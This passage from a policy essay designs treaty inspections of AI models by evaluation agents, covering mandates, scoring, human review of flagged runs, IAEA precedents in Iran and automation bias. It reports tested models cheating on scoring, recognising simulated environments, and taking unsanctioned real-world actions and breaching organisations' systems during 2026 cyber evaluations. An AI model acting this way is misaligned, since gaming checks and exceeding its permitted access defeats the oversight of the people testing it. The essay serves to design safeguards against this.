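Opponents of the standard can object that "meaningful" does not specify how many minutes are enough or how much an official must understand. Two honest assessors could disagree about the ten-minute approval. The inspectorate would be tempted to call every signature meaningful, while an accused state would be tempted to deny that any were. The American objection to a single threshold draws on this difficulty. Russia goes further and wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Even Ukraine, which supported the September draft, said that control and judgment were not entirely defined and that some actors could exploit the gap.

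Panama's delegate answered that after more than ten years of discussion the idea is neither new nor vague. Open standards are also common in law. Ukraine's delegate cited the "reasonable military commander" test, which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used to judge whether an attack was lawful. The test contains no numbers, and judges apply it case by case. The ICRC made a similar point about the measures in the draft, which restrict a weapon's area and duration of use without setting a maximum for either.

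How well that reply works depends on the body that applies the standard. The tribunal had judges, but the weapons talks have no court or binding text. An inspectorate could do better by writing minimum steps into its own rules. For example, the rules could require a person to read every flagged run that could change the outcome, and require the report to give the result under each way of counting. State A's lawyers could then use the inspectorate's logs to check whether its staff had taken those steps.

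Officials can go through such steps without thinking, for instance by leaving a report open on the screen for two hours. An assessor would therefore need to ask the official in person what evidence would have led to a refusal. In State A's case, if the inspectorate counts cheated runs as failures, a good answer would be that the official would have refused if 20 or fewer of the 80 flagged successes had held up. Twenty plus the 480 unflagged successes would put the model at exactly 50%, and the treaty forbids only a rate above that.

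## Setting the mandate and designing the tests

State A's 1,000 runs give a success rate of 56%, 52% or 48%, depending on how the inspectorate counts the flagged runs. Anyone who chooses the counting rule after the runs will know which choice clears State A. Researchers in other fields guard against this by preregistration, which means agreeing on the method before collecting data.

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, applies the idea to AI, advising evaluators to write, review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It does not cover building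 new tests, testing agents or interpreting results, though the network says many of the practices also apply to agents. An inspectorate would need rules for all three.

### What people decide before an agent starts

People have to settle seven things, in this order: the treaty rule being tested, the threshold, the task list, how much effort to spend drawing out the model's abilities, the scoring rule, the stopping rule, and what the agent may access.

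State A's treaty rule forbids a high success rate only where the extra safeguards are missing, so a compliance test has to cover both. Agents can measure the success rate by themselves, but checking the safeguards requires somebody to examine how State A offers the model to its users. An agent with a general instruction to "check compliance" might well concentrate on the success rate because it can score that. The International Network warns that automation pulls tests toward whatever a machine can grade easily, and advises evaluators to treat automated grading as a separate design decision.

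The member states should set the threshold, because an agent that could change the 50% limit would be making policy. States also have to decide how far above the limit a score must be to count as a breach. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% complies, but if the runs are independent, it would score above 50% by chance in about 49% of 1,000-run tests. Requiring a score of at least 53% would cut that to about 3%, but a model with a true rate of 52%, which breaks the rule, would then pass almost three times in four. State A's treaty has no such margin, so 501 successes in 1,000 runs are enough for a breach.

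The choice of tasks can affect a test result more than the choice of model. The network's third joint exercise, whose results came out in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025), included two openly released models and two sets of hacking puzzles. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on one set and 11% on the other. If the threshold were 50%, an agent that chose the tasks would in effect decide whether the model crossed it.

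Elicitation means adjusting instructions, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. An agent that stops too early will underestimate the model and may miss a violation, while one that keeps adjusting until the scored tasks succeed will overestimate it, because it has fitted the method to those tasks. The International Network describes this second error as one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and tells evaluators to practise on separate tasks. It suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score as a starting point. At that ratio, 100 scored tasks would need roughly 230 to 400 practice tasks, although the network adds that the absolute number usually matters more than the percentage.

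People also have to set each run's budget of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. In the joint exercise, one model used up its budget in about 81% of its failures on the harder puzzles. Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens barely helped, so it was not the main obstacle. Seah and colleagues advise testers to find the point where extra tokens stop helping and to set the budget above it. If an agent chose the budget during the test, it could make a model look weaker by cutting the model's attempts short.

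The scoring rule has to specify how to combine repeated attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on every attempt scores 20% if each run is counted, but about 89% if a task counts as solved when any of ten attempts works. On the easier puzzles in the joint exercise, both models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about half the tasks. State A's treaty refers to runs, so the inspectorate must count runs.

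The rule must also cover cheating. If the treaty is meant to establish whether a model can do a task, a run that succeeded through a loophole should not count. If the tasks involve breaking into computers, State A's rivals could reply that a model able to alter the scoring program has shown some of the skill being tested. Member states should settle that argument in the mandate, because it makes a difference of eight percentage points in State A's case. The mandate could also require the agents to close the loophole and repeat the run, but only after a person has approved the fix. Agents would still have to judge many runs, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes that AI judges cannot yet reliably replace people in that work.

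A stopping rule sets when testing ends. Suppose an agent checks the score after every 100 runs and may stop as soon as it is above 50%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would then have about an 80% chance of failing the inspection, compared with 49% if the agent had to finish all 1,000 runs. The agent could cause this without intending any harm to State A, just by stopping when the result looked clear.

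The mandate must also specify which machines, files, networks and people the agent and the tested model may reach. Instructions are a weak limit. When testers in the joint exercise removed one of the models' main tools, the models usually found a simple way to do the same work with another. In the part of the exercise on fraud and private data leaks, the testers used simulated tools that could not affect the real world, but the two tested models appeared to notice the simulation in a few attempts. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so people have to weigh realism against safety before the test begins.

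### Errors that testers build in

The joint exercise was meant to improve methods rather than rank models, and its most useful results for an inspectorate concern the testers' own mistakes. Seah and colleagues report that an incorrect file name in one puzzle's instructions directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Both models failed all ten attempts at another puzzle, whose file was on the internet. The test machine could not reach the file, though a person could open it in an ordinary browser.

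A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The search was crude, and a stronger model might have found a way around many of the faults. But 13% of State A's 440 failures would be about 57 runs. If reviewers counted all 80 flagged runs as failures, State A would have 480 successes, and only 21 more from repairing and repeating those 57 runs would put it above the threshold.

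Errors in the criteria were harder to notice. The first instructions for the AI judges listed only ways to fail, and the judges gave failure marks to some successful runs until the testers defined success as well. The testers also disagreed about whether an agent that sends a patient's data to a doctor has leaked it. They recommend agreeing on such cases before testing.

People also make mistakes when they write the report. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues find that higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F. Their summary of findings and the summary on UK AISI's website swap the two models. An accused state's lawyers would look for this sort of mistake, so an inspectorate would need someone to check the text of a finding against the data.

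### How much freedom to give the agent

A fixed script is the easiest method to explain because State A can rerun it. However, it covers only what its designers thought of and repeats their mistakes in every run.

An agent that may vary the tests within approved limits would discover a misnamed file. It could also try several ways of putting the same task to a model, which matters because a badly suited instruction reveals little about what the model can do. The International Network usefully distinguishes scoring, which should be the same for every model, from the way testers put the task, which may differ if the purpose is to find the limit of a model's ability. With such variations, however, State A can no longer reproduce the test exactly. It could also complain that the agent tried 40 approaches on its model and five on a rival's, so the mandate should allow the same number of variations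 for every state's model.

An agent that writes its own tests has the widest coverage because it can look for abilities that are not on the list. A state also cannot train its model to fail tests that do not yet exist. But nobody knows how hard the new tests are. An agent could write 100 easy tasks on which almost any model would score above 50%, and the inspectorate would have to defend each task as well as each answer. Results from such tests are better treated as leads that could persuade member states to approve a new mandate, and they should not count toward a finding under the old one.

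For the scored runs, the agent should vary its approach within limits. It could rephrase an instruction, choose the order of its attempts or install a tool from an approved list without asking, as long as the run record shows what it did and why. A person should approve anything that extends what the agent or the model can access, and any change to what a score means, such as adding a task, changing the time limit, or excluding or repeating a run.

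The person who approves a change should not see the running score. Someone who knew that State A stood at 49.8% would know which way each decision was likely to push the result. Approval requests also have to be rare, because an inspector who gets 200 a day will soon grant them without reading them.

### Who authorises the scope and who can stop a run

Two accidents in 2026 began with settings that people had chosen or failed to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in August that models had acted against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, and a single model took 17 of those actions. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases human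 vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented it.

Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. They had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Nobody had told the models not to use the connection for other purposes. In some runs, a faulty instruction also made the task appear to have no permitted solution. The actions began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not detect them until 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

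Anthropic's Claude models breached the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic found the incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI had disclosed a breach of its own. OpenAI later said that a misconfiguration at the same contractor had also given its models internet access, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). An inspectorate that hired one contractor for every inspection could repeat the same error in every state.

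Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were involved. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them, so reading samples afterwards is a poor safeguard against rare accidents. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also said that detection after the fact would not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. An inspectorate would need software that monitors connections during the test and a person on duty to act on its alarms.

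In both accidents, the models under test took the actions, while people controlled the settings. An evaluation agent that controlled the settings could make matters worse. In the joint exercise, for example, one puzzle depended on an internet file that was out of reach. An agent told to make every task solvable might open a connection to fetch the file, and the tested model could then use that connection too. A named person should therefore authorise each connection, and an engineer should test before the first run that no others exist, a check that Anthropic and its contractor lacked.

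Better training may not be enough to make models stop by themselves. Of the three Claude models involved, the newest did stop once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic calls the pattern encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, and says that even this model went further than the company wanted. An inspectorate would also test models from developers with very different training. In State A's inspection, testers have to measure the model with its safeguards switched off, because the treaty requires extra safeguards on any model above the line. This makes the tested model more dangerous than the one the public uses, and both accidents happened under that condition.

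It should be much easier to stop a run than to restart it. The inspector on duty should be able to stop everything at once without asking a superior or giving a reason, because a mistaken stop wastes a few hours. A restart should need written approval from someone senior who has read an account of what happened. State A's officials also need a way to stop a test that threatens their own systems, but they could use it to avoid a bad result. Who pays if a test damages somebody's property is a separate legal matter.

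### A one-page mandate for State A

The member states, or a committee acting for them, could approve the following text before the inspection:

1. Rule: State A may not deploy, without the extra safeguards, a model that succeeds in more than 50% of runs on the agreed tasks. Agents measure the success rate. Two human inspectors check which safeguards State A applies to the deployed model.
2. Threshold: More than 500 successes in 1,000 runs is above the line. The report gives the margin of error. The inspectorate may not move the line.
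3. Tasks: An inspector draws 100 tasks by lot from a sealed pool of 500, which experts from several states have agreed under a duty of secrecy. The other 400 are for practice.
4. Effort: Agents practise on the 400 tasks for up to ten days with the model's safeguards switched off, and inspectors approve a fixed budget for each run. The agents then freeze their method, apart from an approved list of variations.
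5. Scoring: A success requires the model to do the task by a permitted route. Agents may flag a run but may not rescore or discard it. If a human reviewer confirms cheating, the run counts as a failure. If reviewers cannot settle a flag, the report gives the rate under each way of counting.
6. Stopping: Agents complete ten runs of every task, whatever the score. They pause after every 100 runs until an inspector has read a sample.
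7. Limits: The agents and the model work on sealed machines without an outside connection. The duty inspector or State A's liaison officer may stop any run. Only the head of the inspection may restart it, in writing.

Suppose on the third day an agent reports that six of the tasks refer to a file that does not exist. The agent may not edit the tasks, so it sends the problem to the duty inspector. The head of the inspection, who has not seen the score, approves a repair and orders all 60 runs of those tasks to be repeated. Repeating only the failures would be unfair to State A. If 20 of the 60 had succeeded and the model's real chance of success was one in three, rerunning the 40 failures would add about 13 successes. State A's rate would rise by more than a percentage point even if the missing file had made no difference.

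Suppose that on the fifth day of a test, State A's liaison officer stops it, saying that an agent has touched a protected system. The stop takes effect at once, and the inspectors compare the run record with the list of permitted machines. If the officer is right, the inspectorate must report an incident against itself. If the officer is wrong and State A still refuses to let the test resume, the inspectorate can report a refusal of access, and the member states then decide the matter. The mandate should set a deadline for resolving the dispute, perhaps 48 hours, or State A could stop the test indefinitely without formally refusing.

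A model that would normally look things up online may do worse on a sealed machine, and inspectors may then miss a finding they should have made. They can reduce this risk by loading approved tools and reference material beforehand. AISI is building controls that allow some connections and block others, and an inspectorate might adopt them once outsiders have tested them.

State A may object most to the sealed pool, because it has to accept a score on tasks its officials have not read. Before the test, the inspectorate could give it a digital fingerprint of the pool, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Afterwards State A could read the 100 scored tasks, check them against the code and challenge any that were faulty. But it could then train future models on those tasks, so the inspectorate would have to write 100 new ones before its next visit.

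## Reviewing flagged results

When the agents finish testing State A's model, human reviewers have 80 flagged successes to examine. Under the mandate, a flagged run becomes a failure only if a person confirms that the model cheated, so the reviewers have to work out what happened in each one. They also have to allow for tricks that the software did not detect.

### How many of the flags are right

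Suppose the model cheated in 20 of its 560 successes. The software catches 18 of those, or 90%, and wrongly flags 62 of the other 540, or about 11.5%. Only 18 of the 80 flags, or 22.5%, are then correct. Honest successes outnumber cheated ones by 27 to one, so even a modest error rate on the honest runs produces more false flags than correct ones.

If the software's two rates stay the same, the share of correct flags falls as cheating becomes rarer:

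| Cheated runs among the 560 successes | Cheated runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Cheated runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 53 | 63% | 10 |
| 50 | 45 | 59 | 43% | 5 |
| 20 | 18 | 62 | 22.5% | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 63 | 12.5% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 0% | 0 |

The software would put about 64 flags on a model that never cheated, compared with 80 on State A's model. The number of flags is therefore a poor guide to the amount of cheating, and a government told only of "80 suspected cheats" would be misled. The designers could raise the threshold for flagging, but the software would then probably miss more real cases.

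The two missed cheats are among the 480 unflagged successes, so reviewers who read only flagged runs would never see them. Reading a random 150 of the 480 would give them only about an even chance of finding at least one. The sample is more useful for estimating the most cheating the software could have missed. If none of the 150 involved cheating, the reviewers could be 95% confident that the model had cheated in no more than seven of the 480, which would change the success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points. With a sample of 50, the limit would be about 26 runs. The reviewers should choose the sample at random, because software that overlooks a trick will probably overlook it again when it picks runs for people to read.

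Reviewers should also sample State A's 440 failures, partly to find tests that were impossible to pass. Seah and colleagues advise testers to check the logs to confirm that every task was possible, and to consider leaving out tasks where the model repeatedly ran into faults. Their keyword search suggested two figures for the share of failures caused by faults. If the lower figure, 13%, is right, a sample of 50 would include about six or seven such failures.

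If each reader spends half an hour on a run, and two people read each flagged run while one person reads each of 200 sampled runs, the work would take 180 hours. Two inspectors could do it in a little over two weeks.

### AI judges against human raters

An inspectorate might try to shorten those two weeks by having a second AI system sort the flags. The network's 2025 joint exercise offers some evidence on how well that would work. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, two AI models judged whether other models had behaved safely on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and people rated the same attempts.

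Seah and colleagues report that the larger judge, Model C, disagreed with the human rater in about 23% of cases on average, and the smaller judge, Model D, in about 28%. The rate varied by language, from 15% to 36% for Model C and from 23% to 41% for Model D. Both judges tended to do worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Model D's developer claims support only for English.

These figures cover only the choice between pass and fail. If a judge and a person both failed an attempt but for different reasons, that counted as agreement.

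Some of the judges' mistakes were plain. In one task, the judges classed a user's request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. In another, a judge recorded an "outright refusal" even though it had noted that the tested model began the harmful task. Other cases were closer to a difference of opinion. When a model started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it had not finished.

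The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In State A's case, a lenient judge would clear runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes would raise State A's rate, which would work against the state. If the judge differed from a human reviewer on 23% of the 80 flagged runs, they would disagree on about 18 runs, or 1.8 percentage points.

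A disagreement rate is not an error rate, however, because the human raters also disagreed with each other. Some saw harm where others did not, and some gave a pass or a fail where others marked the attempt as impossible to rate. The raters could also consult the judges' verdicts, which the organisers kept off the main rating sheet to avoid swaying them. If some raters looked at the verdicts first, automation bias may have hidden part of the disagreement. Each figure comes from a single run per task, and the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may agree with people more often. Detecting cheating is also a different task from detecting leaks, so an inspectorate would have to measure its own judge on its own kind of task.

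A separate trial by Korean testers suggests that when a judge's labels are the main evidence, it can be hard to tell a labelling error from a real difference between models. Larger models generally passed more of the safety tests than smaller ones, but one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version. The testers suspected that the judge had mislabelled some results, but they did not establish whether this was the cause or the larger model really behaved differently.

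An AI judge could still be useful after the human review. Two people would read each flagged run and record their verdicts, and then the judge would give its own. If its verdict differed from theirs, a third person would read the run. The judge could not close a case.

### Fordow, 2023

The IAEA has long experience with irregular results that may or may not indicate a violation. On 21 January 2023, its inspectors arrived without notice at Fordow, an underground plant where Iran enriches uranium, and found that Iran had connected two cascades, or chains of centrifuges, differently from how it had declared. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran replied that it had made the change on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, later attributed the IAEA's report to "a mistake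 by an inspector", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress*.

On 22 January the inspectors took environmental samples, which pick up microscopic particles, at the plant's product sampling point. The laboratory found particles containing up to 83.7% U-235. Iran had declared that it was enriching to 60%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. In a statement published by the UK government, Britain, France and Germany called the result "grossly inconsistent" with the declared level.

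Iran answered on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred" when it started the process in November 2022 or when it replaced the cylinder that feeds uranium into the cascades. If that was true, most of the product should still have been at 60%. On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November and found that it was at 60%, the IAEA reported two days later.

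The cylinder test was useful but not decisive. Gas mixes inside a cylinder, so a brief spike would barely show there, and any uranium Iran had drawn off into another container would not show at all. Between 22 February and 19 March the inspectors met Iranian officials at the plant and in Tehran, obtained operating data and compared it with their own measurements. The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had also let the inspectors talk to scientists involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief*.

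On 30 March, 67 days after taking the samples, the Agency wrote to Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with its explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. The wording was deliberately cautious, since the evidence did not contradict Iran's account but the Agency did not claim to have proved it. The Agency had seen no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60%, but said it could rule out a diversion only after its yearly check of the plant's whole stock. Inspectors made that check in late April and early May, and the Agency was still evaluating the results when Grossi reported on 31 May. The Agency had also installed its first enrichment monitors at Fordow and at a pilot plant in Natanz. Grossi told the Board in June that these would detect such variations in enrichment sooner.

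### Imported parts, 2003 to 2006

An earlier case in Iran took far longer, partly because the Agency had reason to distrust what Iran told it. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz. Iran had declared no such material and denied having enriched any uranium. It said the particles had come in on equipment bought abroad, according to PBS (2003).

Inspectors also wanted to sample a workshop in Tehran belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company, where Iran had tested centrifuges. Iran refused them access in February 2003 and sampling in March. It also renovated part of the building to hide the use of nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). The IAEA reported that when inspectors took samples there in August, the laboratory again found enriched particles, some highly enriched,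 that did not match Iran's declarations.

In September the Board of Governors gave Iran until the end of October to declare every imported part that it said was contaminated (IAEA, 2003). Iran later admitted that it had fed uranium gas into centrifuges at the workshop in 1999 and 2002, so its denial of any enrichment was false.

Iran's account of the particles could still be true. Otherwise, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*, Iran either had run undisclosed enrichment experiments or was hiding enriched material it had bought or made. The United States accused Iran of making the material, and some evidence supported the accusation. The Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure* says an Agency report found that contamination in one room at the workshop suggested "more than just trace quantities".

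Inspectors could test Iran's explanation outside Iran. If the parts had arrived contaminated, similar parts from the same supply network, and the places where the network had stored them, should carry similar particles. In early 2005 the Agency returned to places in another country where Iran said the network had stored the parts, and took more samples at one of them. In May a different country sent the Agency a number of centrifuge components, and the Agency's laboratory finished analysing swabs from them in early August.

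According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the results tended, "on balance, to support" a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. An unnamed diplomat had already told the press that the tests had traced the particles to imported equipment, and Iran's foreign ministry said it was sure that the source was not internal (Associated Press (2005)). Neither statement included the Agency's qualifiers "on balance" and "most".

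According to its report to the Board, the IAEA was still analysing in November 2005 where the rest of the particles, the low-enriched ones and some of the highly enriched ones, had come from. It was still investigating in early 2006, almost two and a half years after the samples were taken at the workshop. In November 2007 it could not yet draw conclusions about the wider question of the original nature of parts of Iran's enrichment programme.

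Iran had lied about enrichment but was probably telling the truth about most of the contamination. An inspector who treated the lie as proof that Iran was also lying about the contamination would have made a false accusation on that point. But without checking Iran's explanation that the contamination came from imported parts, an inspector could not have answered the American charge.

### Six steps from flag to decision

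In both cases the argument was about where the particles had come from, since hardly anyone disputed that they were there. A reviewer of AI tests must first check whether the flag is right, because on the figures above more than three flags in four are wrong. Suppose the software flags the fourth run of task 37, in which State A's model had to find a flaw in a program. The model succeeded in under a minute after opening a file whose name suggested an answer key.

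Software can do most of the work of preserving the record. It should store the log where the evaluation agents can add entries but cannot change them, along with the exact version of the model, its tools and the files it could reach. It should then take a digital fingerprint of everything it stores. An inspector and State A's liaison officer check the fingerprint together and seal the store.

The mandate should also specify who may open the store. In Iran, the Agency's cameras kept recording from February 2021 to June 2022, but Iran withheld the recordings. The Agency then removed the equipment at Iran's request and left it in the country under seal. In May 2023 the Agency was still asking for the data.

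**Reproducing the event.** An agent can repeat the run under the same conditions, but a person should decide how many times. A language model may cheat in one run and not in the next. If it uses a trick in one run out of five, ten repeats will miss the trick about 11% of the time and 20 repeats about 1%. A few clean repeats are therefore weak evidence that the model did not cheat. The repeats are evidence about what caused the flag, but they do not replace the scored run. They also have to happen before State A changes the model or ends the inspectors' access.

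The reviewer should list possible innocent explanations for a flagged result before reading the agent's account of why it raised the flag. The agent can then add to the list. In task 37, for example, the file may have contained only formatting instructions, the model may have opened it after finding the flaw, or the task's designers may have meant the model to use it.

Iran stood to gain if the Agency accepted its innocent explanation, but State A gains if the reviewers conclude that its model cheated, because that lowers the model's success rate. A state could even train its model to leave traces of cheating after doing the work honestly, so the list of what counts as innocent should include staged cheating.

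The best way to test the explanations is with a test that would give a different result under each one, as the swabs of imported parts did. For task 37, the reviewer asks an agent to replace the file with one containing a false answer and run the task 20 times. Replacing the file changes what the model can access, so the mandate requires a person to approve it. If the model gives the false answer in 16 of the 20 runs, it is copying. If it ignores the false answer and finds the flaw, the file was probably irrelevant.

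The agent might also delete the file and find that the model then succeeds in nine runs out of 20. The model can evidently do the task sometimes, but the scored run still counts as a failure unless the model did the work by a permitted route in that run. A person has to read the original log to decide whether it did. The order of events matters most, and an agent can mark when the model opened the file and when its answer first appeared.

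Many false flags will share a cause. If four badly designed tasks produced 40 of the 62 flags, one test per task might explain nearly all 40. An agent can group the runs by likely cause, but a person should still look at each record, since a real case of cheating may be among 39 harmless runs.

Only a person should question the state. A government is entitled to deal with an official who can follow up an evasive answer, and an answer may depend on secrets that State A would disclose to one named inspector but not to a machine. The inspector should ask for a written account and supporting data before revealing the test results, because State A may then commit itself to a claim that the tests can contradict. In its letter about Fordow, Iran named two occasions on which a spike "may" have occurred, and the inspectors could compare that account with the operating data. For State A, the equivalent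 data would be its own earlier logs. If the model habitually copies answer keys, its developers have probably seen it do so before.

Two reviewers have to agree before closing a flag, and they should record which explanation they accepted, which tests they relied on and what new evidence would reopen the case. If the evidence is consistent with State A's account but doesn't confirm it, they should word their conclusion as carefully as the Agency did in its letter on Fordow. If they cannot explain a run, they should escalate it as an anomaly.

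Anomalies should go to the head of the inspection if the reviewers disagree, if no available test can distinguish between the remaining explanations, or if State A withholds what the test needs. Any sign that State A has tampered with the model or the record should go to the head immediately. An agent can track deadlines and send the head the file when one passes, which helps prevent reviewers from leaving an awkward case open indefinitely.

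Escalation does not guarantee an answer. In 2019 and 2020 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found uranium particles at three places in Iran that the government had never declared as nuclear sites. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), its Board passed resolutions in June and November 2022 calling for an explanation, but Iran had given no technically credible one by the end of February 2023. The IAEA kept the matter open, reporting the particles as unexplained and warning that it could not confirm that Iran's declarations were correct and complete until Iran accounted for them.

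## Keeping reviewers from deferring to the machine

The two inspectors who read State A's flagged runs start out suspicious, because software has marked each run as possible cheating. The software left the other 480 successes unmarked, which an inspector may take as a sign that they are sound. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking, can cause errors in both cases. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person acts on a wrong prompt, and an error of omission when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

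In State A's case, errors of commission lower the success rate and could lead to a missed violation, while errors of omission raise it and could lead to a false accusation.

### The flight simulator experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were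 always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Those who thought the aid erred more often made fewer errors themselves, but general suspicion of the machine was not enough to make people check the gauges each time.

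Students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An organisation that judged such an aid by the total score would approve of it and might never notice the new kind of mistake.

If State A's model cheated in 20 of its 560 successes, as in the earlier example, 62 of the 80 flags are wrong and the correct count is 540, or 54%. If the inspectors accepted wrong flags as often as Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, they would discard about 40 honest successes along with the 18 correctly flagged ones, and count 502. Two more such mistakes would lower the count to 500, and the inspectorate would clear a state that had broken the treaty.

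Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes much of the problem to attention. People become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete with monitoring it. The review found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

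The size of the effect varies a good deal, however. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it does not show what participants would have missed if the AI had given no warning.

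Reviewers seem to defer to the machine more when disagreeing takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. An inspector who can accept a flag with one click but must write a page to reject it faces the same incentive.

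### Radiologists and doctors given wrong advice

Students in a simulator have little at stake and little experience, so studies of professionals are more relevant to an inspectorate. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system but that the researchers had written. According to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

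A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine readers brain scans with and without AI marks. Some of the marks pointed to aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) that were not there. The table shows the results of both experiments at three levels of experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans without an aneurysm rated clear, no AI | The same scans rated clear, false AI mark |
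|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The most experienced mammogram readers did much better than the novices but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The most experienced readers of brain scans did not change their ratings, but each figure in the last two columns comes from only 30 readings.

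Sánchez points out that the mammogram experiment used a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use have, and that no patient depended on the answers. The error rate is less of an objection for State A, where, on the figures above, most of the software's flags would be wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may be the more useful detail, because an inspectorate that trained its staff on clear examples, in which the software was always right, would be teaching them to rely on it.

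Both experiments mostly concern errors of commission. For omissions, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten professional breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the figures may overstate the effect in a real clinic.

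Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to resist than a box drawn on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could choose to read ChatGPT's diagnosis of each. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six diagnoses. These doctors averaged 73.3% for their reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%.

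After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three tampered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. They were free to ignore ChatGPT, and about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage, but it did not prevent it.

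### Errors in safeguards software

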